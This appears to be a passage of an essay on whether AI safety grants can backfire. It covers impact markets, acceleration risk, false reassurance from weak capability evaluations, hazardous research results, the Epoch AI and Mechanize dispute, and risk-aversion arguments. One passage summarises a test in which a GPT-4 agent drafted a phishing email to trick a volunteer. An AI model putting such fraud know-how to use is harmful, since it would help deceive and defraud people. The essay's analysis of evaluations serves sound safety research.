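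The idea appeals to hits-based funders because it is easier to see what worked than to predict what will. Alexander (2022), in *Impact Markets*, gives penicillin as an obvious success and flying cars as an obvious failure. If only a tenth of projects succeed, the funder has to evaluate only a tenth as many projects, and investors bear the cost of the failures.

Alexander also gives an example of how this can go wrong. A project costs $1 million and will cure malaria in Senegal, a benefit worth $5 million, but there is a 25% chance that the treatment gives people cancer and does $100 million of harm. Investors sell their certificates for $5 million if the project goes well. If it goes badly, the certificates are worth nothing, but nobody can make the investors pay for the harm. They expect to receive 0.75 × $5 million = $3.75 million for their $1 million, so they invest.

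The expected result for everyone together is 0.75 × 5 − 0.25 × 100, or −$21.25 million, before counting the project's cost. (Alexander's figure is −$20 million because he includes the $5 million benefit in every case.) An ordinary charity that did this calculation would refuse to fund the project.

Ofer and Cotton-Barratt (2022) gave the fullest critique in *Impact markets may incentivize predictably net-negative projects*. They argued that resale makes the problem worse, because a certificate's price depends on the most that any future buyer might pay. Even if 99 careful funders refuse to fund a project, its certificates will still be valuable if investors expect one careless funder to buy them. Ordinary grantmaking has a similar weakness, since a project needs only one willing funder. But in an impact market, a project can be funded without anyone thinking it is a good idea, as long as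 it has some chance of ending well.

Ofer and Cotton-Barratt also noticed that people who set up an impact market face the same incentives. They could sell certificates in their own work if the market does a lot of good, but they lose little if it does harm. Ofer and Cotton-Barratt therefore wanted funders to pay for such work only in advance. They tentatively judged that launching impact markets at the time would do more harm than good in expectation, though they supported more research.

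Quadratic funding tops up people's donations from a central pot and favours projects with many small donors. It has a related gap, because donors can increase a project's funding but people it would harm have no way to reduce it. *A Flexible Design for Funding Public Goods* (2018) considers letting them pay to do so. However, good projects may then get too little money, and people could use the power against projects they simply dislike.

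### Can a market charge for harm?

Drescher, who was building an impact market, proposed the main remedy. Funders would pay for either the value people could have expected from a project beforehand or the value it turned out to have, whichever was lower. In the malaria example, the value expected beforehand is negative, so the certificates are worthless even if the cure works, and nobody invests.

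Taken literally, though, a cap like this would also end hits-based giving. A harmless $1 million project with a 10% chance of producing $50 million of benefits has an expected value of $5 million, which makes it an excellent bet. With the payout capped at $5 million, investors have a 10% chance of receiving that amount, so they expect to get back only half of their stake.

Funders could avoid this by using the earlier estimate only to decide whether a project qualifies, and then paying for the full result. Drescher's team suggested a short version of this, in which a project must look good and "non-risky" before it starts. But if "non-risky" only means positive expected value, investors would still count harm as zero for qualifying projects, and so would value the engineers' project at three times the mathematician's.

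Ofer and Cotton-Barratt doubted that funders would stick to the cap, because the simpler rule "buy impact that you like" would spread more easily. People who know that a gamble paid off also tend to think it was a better bet than it was. And a project might start out safe but run into trouble, leading its team to try something reckless because its certificates are about to become worthless.

Readers of the critique proposed making investors put up collateral, which the funder would destroy if the project did harm. In Alexander's example, the investors expect a profit of $2.75 million and have a 25% chance of losing the collateral, so the collateral would have to exceed $11 million to deter them from funding a $1 million project. Someone would also have to estimate the possible harm of every project in advance, which the market was supposed to make unnecessary. A rival market could attract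 investors by requiring no collateral, though the charitable funders who eventually buy the certificates might refuse to use it.

Requiring the project to buy insurance against any harm it does seems more promising. Insurers would estimate the danger, and a trusted panel would only have to assess harm that actually happened. In the malaria example, a fair premium is 25% of $100 million, or $25 million, which would stop the project immediately. The project has to buy the policy at the start, because once it has succeeded and can sell certificates, the danger has passed and insurance would cost almost nothing.

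I think insurance has a more serious limit for the kind of harm that worries AI safety funders. An insurer can't pay out more than it owns, and if a catastrophe kills everyone, nobody is left to make a claim. Insurers also have no past cases to base a price on.

Betting against harmful projects doesn't work. If a certificate has a 10% chance of being worth $1 million and is otherwise worthless, its right price is $100,000, however much harm the project might do. Anyone who bets that this price is too high will lose money on average.

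In reply to the critique, Drescher's team said they had spent most of June 2021 to March 2022 thinking about what could go wrong. They ran a single website, could remove any certificate, and were willing to approve each one before it appeared. They also noted that prize contests have long rewarded good results without punishing bad ones, and don't routinely cause catastrophes. This is a fair reply for small, closely supervised markets, but a weaker one for the large, open markets that the critics feared most, which no single organisation could shut down.

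Others asked why charities should meet a standard that startups don't, since the law deliberately limits investors' losses so that enough people will back new companies. One response was that a harmful startup usually stops growing and its victims can sue, whereas some of these charitable projects could do lasting damage before anyone noticed. Also, the projects that only an impact market would fund are ones that every ordinary charitable funder has missed or turned down, and some of those rejections will have been for good reasons.

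### What happened in the trials

Alexander and Manifold tested the idea in 2023 with forecasting projects. *Impact market mini grants update* said that $20,000 to $40,000 was available for buying certificates, and explained that the system moves the risks of unsuccessful projects from foundations to investors. This is true of the risk of wasting money, but the risk of harm stays with whoever the project might hurt. According to *Impact market mini grants results*, investors funded 18 projects, and five judges assessed them after about six months. Some had collapsed and cost their investors everything, while others were worth far more than investors had predicted.

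A second trial ran alongside Alexander's ordinary grants in 2024. He gave 33 projects a total of $1.35 million directly, and other projects could then look for investors. *Manifund Q1 retro learnings from impact certs* reports that investors put about $50,000 into 12 of these other projects. Manifund had trouble interesting investors and had not found a case in which certificates led to better funding decisions.

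These trials are weak evidence for or against the critics' prediction about harm, because a small forecasting project can't do much damage. They did show that the system took a lot of effort for small sums. In *What happened to impact markets*, Manifund concluded that its plan to prove the idea through small tests "didn't pan out", partly because few people have the skills of a good early investor.

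Manifund still considers impact markets the best way known to coordinate large-scale philanthropy. For now, it suggests that more charitable founders set up ordinary companies, so that small funders can buy shares early and large ones can pay for good results later. This would replace the certificates with something lawyers and investors already understand, but it would not make anyone pay for harm that victims can't take to court.

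## How an AI safety grant could do harm

Because no market charges projects for the harm they cause, funders have to look for possible harm in the applications they receive. In AI safety, they worry that a grant could speed up AI progress, give false reassurance, spread hazardous information or support policy work that backfires. Some of these harms could be far larger than others, and some would be much easier to undo.

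### Speeding up AI

A grant could speed up AI by paying for a training method that companies adopt, by showing companies what to improve, or by training people who then go to work for them. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), a paper opposing a race to build AI as capable as people, explains that safety researchers can use each new AI system to help them prepare for later ones, and that faster progress gives them less time to do so. If development goes twice as fast, companies replace each system in half the time, so researchers have half as long to use it. No single grant would double the speed of AI progress, but a smaller speedup would also reduce the time researchers have.

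The harm could be very large, since even a slight increase in the chance of an AI catastrophe affects everyone. It would also be hard to undo, because companies would still know a method that works even if governments slowed later development.

In November 2023, Open Philanthropy invited researchers to build benchmarks for AI agents, which are AI systems that take actions such as browsing the web or running code. A benchmark is a standard set of tasks for measuring what AI can do. On its page for applicants, Open Philanthropy acknowledged that these benchmarks might speed up the development of dangerous AI but judged that the benefits were larger, and it went on to give $25 million.

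Ajeya Cotra, who led the programme, surveyed other people about its acceleration risks before launching it. In *Survey on the acceleration risks of our new RFPs*, Cotra (2023) explained that better measurements might reveal commercial uses and attract investment, or help researchers improve their designs faster. She told respondents that she expected the work to bring superhuman AI closer. But she thought it was worth doing because it could convince people that such AI was near, if that was true, and allow precautions that take effect when AI reaches a certain level of ability.

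She wrote to 47 senior people who had spent years working full-time on existential risk from AI, meaning the risk of extinction or something comparably final. Of the 30 who replied, 25 were positive or leaned positive, four had no idea, and one leaned negative. Eleven said their first reaction was to feel torn. The survey is good evidence that few specialists wanted to stop the programme. It is much weaker evidence of how far benchmarks speed up AI, because it collected opinions and more than a third of the people she asked didn't answer.

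When managers of the LTFF discussed whether safety work had sped up AI, one thought that people in the AI safety community who had advanced AI capabilities had nearly always been trying to. The main exception was reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgments of its answers. Some safety researchers worked on applying it, and the manager thought it had made language models commercially viable. The manager also guessed that research aimed at a goal advances it about ten times as much as research that helps by accident. If that is roughly right, most safety research speeds up AI only a little, but an occasional project could speed it up a lot.

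It is just as hard to tell whether paying to train safety researchers ends up supplying staff to AI companies. Some LTFF grantees went on to work at Anthropic or Google DeepMind. But the manager knew people who were interviewing for Anthropic's capabilities teams because they couldn't find secure work in safety, and thought grants would have kept some of them out of AI companies. Counting the grantees who joined companies wouldn't answer the question, since some do safety work there and others would have joined anyway.

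### False reassurance

Safety-washing, which the ARM Fund tries to screen out, doesn't have to be deliberate. Suppose a grantee designs a test for dangerous abilities and a company's new system passes. The company releases the system, and regulators don't intervene. If the test missed a dangerous ability, everyone would have been safer without the test, because the company and regulators would have stayed cautious.

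Open Philanthropy hoped that if agents scored poorly on its benchmarks, experts who feared an imminent catastrophe would worry less for the time being. That would be sensible if the benchmarks were good, but bad ones could give those experts dangerous false reassurance. The funder therefore prioritized construct validity, which is how closely a test reflects what it is supposed to measure. For example, it preferred tasks from real jobs to games, because a high score in a game may be weak evidence of what an agent could do in the world.

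Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, was less hopeful. He told Cotra there was a good chance that such tests would create a false sense of security and fail to measure the real problems. He thought even a good test might not help, because nobody had a workable plan for what to do when it showed that dangerous AI had arrived. He answered "No idea" when she asked whether the programme would do more good than harm.

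By 2025 the funder itself, Coefficient Giving, was warning in *Capability evaluations are not on track* that tests of AI abilities were falling short of the role people expected them to play. It responded by offering to pay for better ones. This supports Soares's worry that people would rely too much on weak tests, though it isn't evidence that anyone has released a dangerous system because of a weak test.

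At worst, false reassurance could do as much damage as speeding up AI, since it could lead a company to release a system that causes a catastrophe. False reassurance is easier to correct, because researchers can publish a test's flaws and companies can stop using it, but this only helps if someone notices the flaws in time. Safety research that works could cause a similar problem if it makes companies confident enough to build something more dangerous than they otherwise would.

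### Hazardous information

Some research results could help people do harm deliberately. Open Philanthropy wanted benchmarks that would show when AI agents could steal billions of dollars, kill thousands of people or develop biological weapons. To build such a benchmark, researchers have to work out the steps involved in causing the harm and which of those steps AI can do.

The funder described a test in which an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-4 tried to trick a volunteer with a fake email. The agent researched its target and wrote a reasonable message, but the web page it made looked unconvincing. A fraudster who read those results would learn to use AI for the email and build the web page by hand.

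That lesson would help a criminal very little. A similar result about biological weapons could help much more, and nobody can take it back once it is public. The size of this harm therefore depends almost entirely on the subject, and the argument for worrying about it is based on what could happen, not on known cases. Researchers can reduce the danger by keeping the most sensitive tasks private. But then fewer people can check the results, so a test meant to settle public disagreements about AI will convince fewer people.

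### Policy work that backfires

The LTFF had a much higher bar for projects that would approach policymakers than for policy research, which some applicants thought was a mistake. One of its managers was worried that advocates might:

- promote a harmful rule;
- turn an issue into a fight between political parties;
- give policymakers the impression that people who care about the long-term future are incompetent or unpleasant to work with;
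- "take up the space", so that better advocates feel they have to work through an existing group or stay away.

A harmful rule could affect a whole country, or several if other governments copied it. But many of the lobbyists, officials and legislators it has to get past will have reasons to weaken it, and a later government can repeal it. Partisanship is probably harder to reverse, because once one party adopts a cause, that party's opponents have a reason to resist even the good parts of it.

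Carrick Flynn's campaign for Congress provides a little evidence about partisanship. Flynn ran as a Democrat on themes from effective altruism, with support from two of the party's largest donors. Someone who thought funders were too cautious about policy pointed out that longtermism hadn't become a partisan issue as a result. This is mildly reassuring, but Flynn lost the primary, so Republicans never had to run against him.

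The LTFF manager agreed that most grants were very unlikely to produce a harmful law or a partisan split, since a project would have to be unusually successful to do either. A bad impression is much easier to make, because a poor advocate can get a meeting with an official without changing any laws. The manager had also seen projects crowd out others in other parts of effective altruism. These more likely harms are smaller, and a better group can often repair them, though that may take more years than AI safety advocates have.

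### Epoch AI and Mechanize

In 2025 a dispute broke out over whether AI safety funding had helped speed up AI. It concerned Epoch AI, a nonprofit founded in 2022 that studies trends in AI and forecasts its effects. Open Philanthropy had supported Epoch since at least April 2023. Its next grant to Epoch was $4,132,488 over two years from February 2025, according to the grant description copied in Longterm Wiki's *Epoch AI — General Support (2025)*. The grant was meant to help people understand the pace of AI progress and forecast the development of advanced AI and its economic effects.

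A grant for forecasting AI capabilities could do harm, although it looks merely speculative because the obvious risk is that nobody uses the research. *Expert Survey* (2025), a study of research priorities in AI reliability and security, gives Epoch as an example of an organisation that does such forecasting, with funding from Open Philanthropy and Jaan Tallinn. One specialist surveyed worried that this kind of research could also enable advances in AI that people could use for good or harm, which might cancel out the safety benefits.

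In April 2025 three Epoch researchers announced a company called Mechanize. Matthew Barnett had already left Epoch, and *A tech founder is getting skewered online* (Dyos, 2025) reported that Tamay Besiroglu, an Epoch founder, and Ege Erdil would follow in about a month. Mechanize would build simulated workplaces where AI agents could learn long, messy tasks that involve interruptions and working with others. It described its potential market as the $60 trillion that workers worldwide earn each year, and its stated goal was "the full automation of the economy". Tech Newsday's *San Francisco Firm Says It Out Loud* (2025) quotes Besiroglu as wanting this to happen "as fast as possible", starting with software engineering.

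Holly Elmore, who runs the campaign group PauseAI US, called Besiroglu a traitor. Zvi Mowshowitz collected more detailed criticism in *You Better Mechanize* (2025). Anthony Aguirre said he greatly respected the founders' work at Epoch but thought the company would be bad for most people and would contribute to AI running out of control. Jan Kulveit argued that tools for turning intelligence into useful work would make more intelligent AI more valuable, and so give companies another reason to race to build it.

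Richard Ngo thought AI safety researchers were very good at finding out what gives people power over AI, such as tests for the most worrying abilities, and that other people then used that knowledge to speed up AI development. He found it especially jarring when the researchers who had done the original work for the public good did this themselves.

Besiroglu replied that he and his co-founders had never belonged to the AI safety community. Tao Lin, who had talked with all three over several years, agreed, saying they had discussed safety in good faith but had never seemed opposed to faster AI. But Oliver Habryka, an LTFF manager, thought they had clearly presented safety as a priority. He cited Jaime Sevilla, another founder of Epoch, who had said he took the risks of AI seriously. Sevilla, who stayed at Epoch, said he had become more sceptical about AI risk as he learned more, and that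 on balance he supported faster development.

Much of the disagreement is about when superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person, will arrive. In the podcast episode *AGI is Still 30 Years Away*, Erdil and Besiroglu estimated that the most advanced AI would arrive in 2045 or later and rejected the idea that AI would rapidly improve itself. (The host, Dwarkesh Patel, disclosed that he had invested in Mechanize.) Mowshowitz accepted that speeding up automation could make sense if they were right. But he thought superintelligence might come much sooner, in which case Mechanize would leave people less time to prepare.

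Open Philanthropy paid for Epoch's research but did not choose to fund Mechanize. Some critics suspected that its money had supported Mechanize's early work through the founders' salaries at Epoch, but one who looked for evidence found only theoretical research on automating jobs. Others objected to benchmarks such as Epoch's FrontierMath because they thought that showing AI companies where their systems fall short would help the companies improve them. Open Philanthropy has described its support for Epoch as a way to produce basic knowledge on questions where experts disagree, such as when the worst risks might appear.

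By that standard the grants went fairly well. Sevilla pointed out that *AI 2027* and *Situational Awareness*, two well-known forecasts of rapid AI progress, both relied heavily on Epoch's work. The grants may have done harm by giving the founders knowledge and a reputation at Epoch that helped them start a company. It is hard to say how much difference this made, because investors were keen to fund this kind of business anyway. Dina (2026) reports in *Bespoke Labs raises $40M to train reliable AI agents* that another company in the same field attracted investment from people at Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta.

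A grantmaker who read Epoch's application carefully would probably not have predicted Mechanize. General support leaves an organisation free to choose its own work, and two years is long enough for people to change their minds. After the announcement, someone suggested that an organisation whose views on safety change might owe its donors any unspent money. Returning it could protect the donors, but it wouldn't stop employees from leaving with what they had learned.

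### Why sorting projects is hard

A funder could try to avoid these problems by funding safety research but not work that makes AI more capable. Open Philanthropy did something like this with its benchmark programme, which excluded projects mainly about designing better agents. It still had to allow some work on agents, because researchers need a good agent to find out what current models can do.

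Two of the resulting grants went to professors who were also developing agents. Open Philanthropy's *Princeton University Software Engineering LLM Benchmark* records $1,045,620 for a project led by Karthik Narasimhan, whose stated research goal was to build intelligent agents. Another $547,452 went to Carnegie Mellon University for a project led by Graham Neubig, a co-founder of a company that makes an AI software developer. *Thoughts on these $1M and $500k AI safety grants* criticised Open Philanthropy for supporting people whose other work advances AI capabilities.

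One reader replied that "advancing capabilities" is too crude a category, because it covers some of the best work anyone could do and some of the worst. The reader thought companies probably had other benchmarks to aim at, so a new one might not speed them up much, while the public would learn something it otherwise wouldn't. The reader was still mildly sceptical of the grants, but mostly because benchmarks like these often disappoint, rather than because they might do harm.

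People's views about the pace of AI progress can have the same effect. A benchmark that helps companies build better agents does little harm if superintelligence is decades away, because there is plenty of time to make those agents safe, but the same help could be dangerous if superintelligence is a few years away. An early warning is also worth more when there is less time left, so a short timeline doesn't show that the benchmark is net-negative in expectation. A short timeline makes both the good and the bad results larger, which turns a speculative project into a risky one.

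Interpretability research, which tries to work out what happens inside AI models, is also difficult to classify. People who expect it to be hard and slow will think the most likely bad result is papers that nobody reads, while those who expect quick success may worry that companies will use the findings to design more powerful models. Habryka told Cotra that he guessed general interpretability research was net-positive, but he was less sure about it than about her benchmarks.

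Habryka's opinion of the benchmarks also depended on scale. He thought spending $5 million to train advanced models to act in a wide variety of games would be bad, but that experiments costing less than about $1 million were probably good. Applications for either could have the same title.

Open Philanthropy later focused on abilities that could contribute to a global catastrophe. Its *Improving capability evaluations for AI governance* offered between $200,000 and $5 million per grant for this and related work. Jonathan Uesato, who answered Cotra's survey, had been more confident about tests of dangerous abilities because they have less to do with making AI better in general. This focus helps, but companies badly want some dangerous abilities. A test of whether AI can do AI research would warn people about runaway progress, but it would also let companies measure how close they are to it.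 Ngo similarly warned in December 2024 that efforts to prepare for automated AI research looked very much like efforts to speed it up.

### Are small grants too small to matter?

A funder might reply that small grants can't affect the pace of AI, because companies already spend so much that the extra money makes no noticeable difference. The engineers with the new training method want $200,000, and Bespoke Labs alone raised 200 times that. A rough calculation with invented numbers shows that this reply is only partly right.

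Suppose companies spend $10 billion a year on making agents more capable, and progress is proportional to spending. An extra $200,000 is 1/50,000 of a year's spending, so it brings future AI forward by 1/50,000 of a year, or about ten minutes. Suppose also that losing a year of preparation would raise the probability of human extinction by one percentage point. With 8 billion people alive, a lost year would cause 80 million expected deaths, and ten lost minutes would cause 80 million ÷ 50,000 = 1,600. By comparison, $200,000 would prevent 80 deaths at a funding bar of one death prevented per $2,500.

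But the same stakes make safety work more valuable. If $1 billion of safety work lowers the probability of extinction by one percentage point, then $200,000 of it prevents 16,000 expected deaths, ten times as many as the speed-up causes. That ratio should be higher for most safety research, since it isn't trying to make AI more capable. If such research speeds up AI only a tenth as much as company spending does, as the LTFF manager's guess suggests, $200,000 of it causes 160 expected deaths. A funder can therefore usually ignore the speed-up from an ordinary small grant.

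The engineers' project is different because every AI company could adopt their method, so the project's effect on the pace of AI depends little on its budget.

| Effect of a $200,000 grant | Expected deaths caused |
|---|---|
| Speeds up AI a tenth as much as company spending (about 1 minute) | 160 |
| Speeds up AI as much as company spending (about 10 minutes) | 1,600 |
| 10% chance of bringing AI forward by a day | 22,000 |
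| 10% chance of bringing AI forward by a month | 670,000 |

If there is a 10% chance that companies adopt the method and speed up as a result, the expected harm exceeds the benefit of an average safety grant once the speed-up is longer than about 18 hours. The method might also make AI much safer than an average grant would, so this risk isn't enough to reject it. But the grant's small size is no reason to skip the investigation.

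All of these inputs are guesses. If companies spend $100 billion a year instead of $10 billion, the numbers in the top two rows fall by a factor of ten and the bottom two stay the same. Mowshowitz reached a similar view without the arithmetic. He had stopped worrying about extra money for AI development and worried instead about which abilities people were working on. The harm also depends on how soon someone else would have had the same idea. If a company was going to publish the engineers' method next week anyway, their grant can bring AI forward by a week at most.

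## Whether possible harm should count for more than its expected value

A funder that has already subtracted a project's possible harm from its possible good might still want to give the harm extra weight. Two imaginary projects help show whether it should. They do equal good on average, but only one can backfire.

Suppose there is a 10% chance that an AI catastrophe will kill everyone. Project A has a 1% chance of cutting that probability by 0.5 percentage points, and otherwise does nothing. Project B has a 2% chance of making the same cut, but also a 1% chance of raising the probability by 0.5 points. The two projects cost the same.

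| | Project A | Project B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of cutting the risk by 0.5 points | 1% | 2% |
| Chance of raising the risk by 0.5 points | 0% | 1% |
| Average cut | 0.005 points | 0.005 points |
| Overall chance of catastrophe | 9.995% | 9.995% |

Project A is speculative and Project B is risky. A cuts extinction risk by an average of 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005 percentage points, and B cuts it by an average of 0.02 × 0.5 − 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005 percentage points. With 8 billion people alive, either project prevents 400,000 deaths on average.

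A funder that cares only about whether the catastrophe happens has no reason to prefer A, even if it is risk-averse. Risk-averse people give extra weight to bad outcomes, but the probability of the worst outcome, extinction, is 9.995% whichever project the funder picks, so the extra weight doesn't favor either one. Anyone who prefers A must therefore either care about something besides whether the catastrophe happens or distrust the numbers.

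### The risk-neutral view

People have good reason to be cautious with their own money, because a second million dollars improves a life less than the first. One of the LTFF's managers knew of no good argument for being risk-averse in altruism, because the case for diminishing returns seemed weak at the scale on which the fund's grants make a difference. The thousandth person a charity saves from malaria has as much to gain as the first. A donor who chooses saving 10 people for certain over an even chance of saving 30 or no one saves five fewer people on average.

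This is a strong position, and hits-based giving largely depends on it. But a risk-neutral funder can still doubt a particular estimate, or learn more before acting.

### Not wanting to have made things worse

A grantmaker might prefer A simply because they don't want to be the person who made an AI catastrophe more likely. In *On the desire to make a difference*, Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues (2022) distinguish this risk aversion about the difference one makes from risk aversion about how the world turns out. They argue that the first kind can't come from pure benevolence, by which they mean wanting the world to be better.

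One of their examples uses a coin flip. If nobody does anything, the world will be worth 10 units on heads and 0 on tails. A donor can add 10 units either way, or take a gamble that adds nothing on heads and slightly more than 20 on tails.

| Value of the world | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 10 | 0 |
| Steady option | 20 | 10 |
| Gamble | 10 | 20 + x |

The steady option gives the world an even chance of 10 or 20. The gamble gives it an even chance of 10 or a bit more than 20, which is plainly better. But donors who dislike risk in their own contribution will compare a certain 10 with a coin flip between 0 and 20 + x, and if x is small they will take the certain 10. Someone who values a contribution by its square root would refuse the gamble until x reached 20. (The paper gives 2.5, which seems to be a slip, since √40 is twice √10.)

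The same can happen with the two projects. If B's chance of success rises from 2% to 2.1%, B prevents 440,000 expected deaths, compared with 400,000 for A. A funder that is afraid enough of doing harm will still pick A, accepting 40,000 more expected deaths to protect its own record.

Groups of donors can do badly in this way too. Greaves and colleagues imagine two people who each choose between a safe project, which saves two lives but also does a little harm, and a risky one, which saves either four lives or none. Exactly one of the two risky projects will succeed, but nobody knows which. If both people take the risk, together they are certain to save four lives and do no harm. If each worries about personally achieving nothing, both choose the safe project, and together they still save four lives but also do some harm.

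Laura Duffy put rough numbers on these attitudes in Rethink Priorities' *How can risk aversion affect your cause prioritization?*, a study by a research organisation that compares charitable causes. She modelled two kinds of project for reducing existential risk. The conservative kind probably helps a little. The risky kind is less likely to have any effect and more likely to backfire if it does, but it has a higher expected value. These are her scores for the versions with long-lasting effects:

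| Funder's attitude | Risky project | Conservative project |
|---|---|---|
| Risk-neutral | 5 | 4 |
| Extra weight on the worst states of the world | 4 | 3 |
| Moderate aversion to risk in the difference made | −5 | −3 |
| Lower aversion to unclear odds | 3 | 4 |
| Higher aversion to unclear odds | −5 | 4 |

A score of 5 means at least 100,000 units of good per $1,000, and −5 means at least 100,000 units of harm. The units differ between rows, so it is more useful to compare the two projects within each row. Many of the inputs are guesses, but the pattern fits the argument about A and B. The risky project stays ahead for someone who fears the worst states of the world, but looks much worse than doing nothing for someone who fears doing harm themselves.

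The conservative project also becomes worse than doing nothing in the third row. Duffy describes a donor who would pass up saving 10 lives for certain in exchange for a chance of saving 1,000 only if that chance were at least 3%. A risk-neutral donor would require 1%, so this donor isn't extremely cautious, but in Duffy's model this donor should still reject every existential-risk project Duffy considered.

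That is a serious problem for hits-based funders who want to use this attitude to screen out risky projects. Project A has only a 1 in 20,000 chance of preventing a catastrophe. A risk-averse rule that squares the probability of success would treat it as 1 in 400 million, so A would be worth almost nothing. Ignoring tiny probabilities doesn't help either. B has a 1 in 10,000 chance of preventing a catastrophe and a 1 in 20,000 chance of causing one. A funder that ignored anything less likely than 1 in 15,000 would overlook A's only benefit and B's only harm, and conclude that B was the safe choice.

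A funder could instead penalise harm but not failure, for example by counting each death it causes as two. Project A would keep its full value and project B would be worth nothing, since 0.01 − 2 × 0.005 = 0. This is consistent with hits-based giving, but the funder would still sometimes pick the project that leaves the world in more danger. It would also need to explain why a death is twice as bad when the funder helped cause it.

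Greaves and colleagues suspect that many donors with these preferences really want their own lives to be more meaningful, and they leave open whether reasons other than benevolence could justify the preferences. Such reasons might justify an individual in applying a stricter threshold to projects that could do harm, but they give much less justification to a foundation that exists to help other people.

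Some of the worry should also fade as a funder makes more grants. If a project like B has any effect, that effect has a one in three chance of being harmful. Across 300 independent projects like B, the harmful ones have only about a 12% chance of outnumbering the helpful ones. But grants aren't independent if the grantmakers chose them all because of one mistaken belief about AI.

### When nobody knows the odds

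Many people would rather bet on an urn with 50 red balls and 50 black ones than on an urn with 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions, whichever colour wins. Economists call this ambiguity aversion. B's 1% chance of backfiring is more like the second urn, because it is a grantmaker's guess and someone equally well informed might say 0% or 3%.

In one standard model, an ambiguity-averse person takes a weighted average of the highest and lowest expected values that fit the evidence. Suppose A's chance of success could be anywhere from 0% to 2%, and B's chance of backfiring anywhere from 0% to 3%. A's expected cut in the risk is then between 0 and 0.01 points, and B's is between −0.005 and 0.01. A funder that puts two-thirds of the weight on the lowest figure values A at about 0.003 points and B at zero. If it puts even more weight on the lowest figure, it will rate B as worse than doing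 nothing, but never A, because A's lowest figure is zero.

This point applies even to a funder that cares only about the world and not about its own record, but it isn't decisive. As Greaves and colleagues note, the background chance of extinction is already extremely unclear, and a project meant to reduce it could make it more or less unclear. If B helps most in the cases where AI is most dangerous, an ambiguity-averse funder may have a reason to prefer B.

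Donors' aversion to ambiguity about their own contributions can also lead them to save fewer lives as a group. Suppose two donors could bet on the urn with unknown proportions, one on red and the other on black, and a win would save slightly more than 10 lives. Exactly one of them would win, so the number of lives they save together would be certain. Yet each might choose the urn with known proportions, where a win saves only 10.

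Duffy's conservative project kept its score of 4 at both levels of ambiguity aversion because it was likely to have an effect and unlikely to backfire. Her risky project's score fell below zero at the higher level. The obvious response to such a project is to investigate it, since a grantmaker can often narrow the range of estimates by talking to people who know the work. If the range stays wide, a somewhat stricter threshold is reasonable. A ban would make sense only for a funder that considered only the lowest estimate, and such a funder would also see no value in A.

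### Waiting before an irreversible step

Even a funder with no aversion to risk or ambiguity may have a reason to hold off. The idea comes from environmental economics. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered whether to develop land or leave it wild. Development is permanent, but preserved land can still be developed later if the wilderness turns out to be worth little. Graham-Tomasi (1993), in *Quasi-Option Value*, explains that the prospect of learning more therefore gives preservation an extra value now, which economists call quasi-option value. It doesn't depend on risk aversion, and it exists even though the research might show that the wilderness is worth less than expected.

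Suppose a year of study would show for certain whether B will help, backfire or do nothing. A funder who waits, and then funds B only if it will help, gets an average cut of 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.01 points, twice as much as from funding B immediately. The same study of A could save only the cost of the grant, so the funder has more to gain from delaying the risky project.

Waiting makes sense only if B would keep enough of its benefit. If a year's delay would more than halve that benefit, perhaps because AI companies will have moved on to different systems, the funder should go ahead now. Refusing can be irreversible too, if the team breaks up or the catastrophe happens first.

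In Graham-Tomasi's model, the information arrives regardless of what the decision-maker does. That makes sense for a rainforest, which ecologists can study while it is still standing, but less so for research, because the engineers with the new training method may have to build it before anyone can tell how much it would speed up AI.

However, the irreversible step is publishing the method, which can't be taken back once AI companies have read about it. A funder could therefore pay for a small private trial, which the engineers can stop, and decide separately whether to publish. Policy work that a later government can reverse needs less of this caution.

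This argument supports investigating risky projects and funding them in stages. It doesn't support a permanent ban, and once there is nothing more to learn, it doesn't justify treating B differently from A.

### The duty not to harm

Most people think that killing someone is worse than failing to save someone. In an example by the philosopher Bernard Williams, a traveller called Jim comes across soldiers who are about to shoot twenty captives. Their captain offers to release nineteen of them if Jim shoots the other. Greaves and colleagues report that most philosophers who discuss the case think Jim should shoot. But those who deny that only results matter generally think he also has a very strong reason not to. If funders have a similar reason not to cause harm, they should count the harm they cause more heavily than the harm they fail to prevent.

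Jim, though, would be killing a particular person on purpose. Project B has a 1 in 20,000 chance of causing a catastrophe as a side effect, and other people would have to build and release the AI. A duty never to risk killing anyone would also rule out driving.

B also puts the same people at risk as it protects. Everyone has a 10% chance of dying in the catastrophe without B and a 9.995% chance with it. Before anyone knows how B will turn out, funding it is in everyone's interest. They can't complain that the funder should have chosen A, because A would have left them with the same 9.995% chance. Someone might still object that nobody asked their permission, but the same objection applies to leaving them with the 10% chance.

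The duty is stronger when one group bears the danger and another gets the benefit. For example, a project might test whether AI agents can defraud pensioners by having the agents steal from real pensioners. A funder should refuse it, however useful the results might be, because the researchers would be using people who had not agreed to take part. When the harm is only a possible side effect but would fall on people who have little to gain, a stricter threshold seems fairer than a ban.

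### Ruin

In *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014) argue that people should refuse certain gambles whatever the odds. If an action might severely harm public health or the environment worldwide, they want its supporters to show with near-certainty that it is safe. They apply this rule only to "ruin", meaning irreversible harm that can spread through a whole system, such as human extinction. They would allow small amounts of nuclear energy, because an accident would stay local, but would severely limit genetically modified crops, because the plants can spread and breed with wild ones.

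They offer two main arguments. The first is that repeated risks add up. Taking a 1 in 10,000 chance of ruin once may seem reasonable, but a society that takes it 10,000 times has a 63% chance of ruin, and one that takes it 50,000 times has a chance of over 99%. The second is that ruin lasts forever, so the harm is infinite. An infinite harm multiplied by any probability above zero is still infinite, so no finite benefit can make up for it.

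Both are arguments against risking extinction for an ordinary benefit, such as a better crop. They don't work against B, because B's benefit is that it makes extinction less likely. A hundred projects like B would have roughly a 0.5% chance of causing the catastrophe, but also a 1% chance of preventing it. And if extinction is infinitely bad, the expected harm is infinite whether the funder chooses A, B or nothing, so the funder can't use expected value to choose between them. It could instead minimise the probability of extinction, but then A and B tie again, and both are better than doing nothing.

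Taleb and colleagues have an answer to this. They argue that people who add something new to ward off a threat are "almost guaranteed to induce unforeseen consequences", and they would rather remove whatever is causing the danger. In AI, that might mean slowing development instead of paying for more technical research. But this is a claim about how often protective projects backfire. If it is correct, B's chance of doing harm is higher than 1% and A isn't harmless, and a funder should put the new numbers into the calculation.

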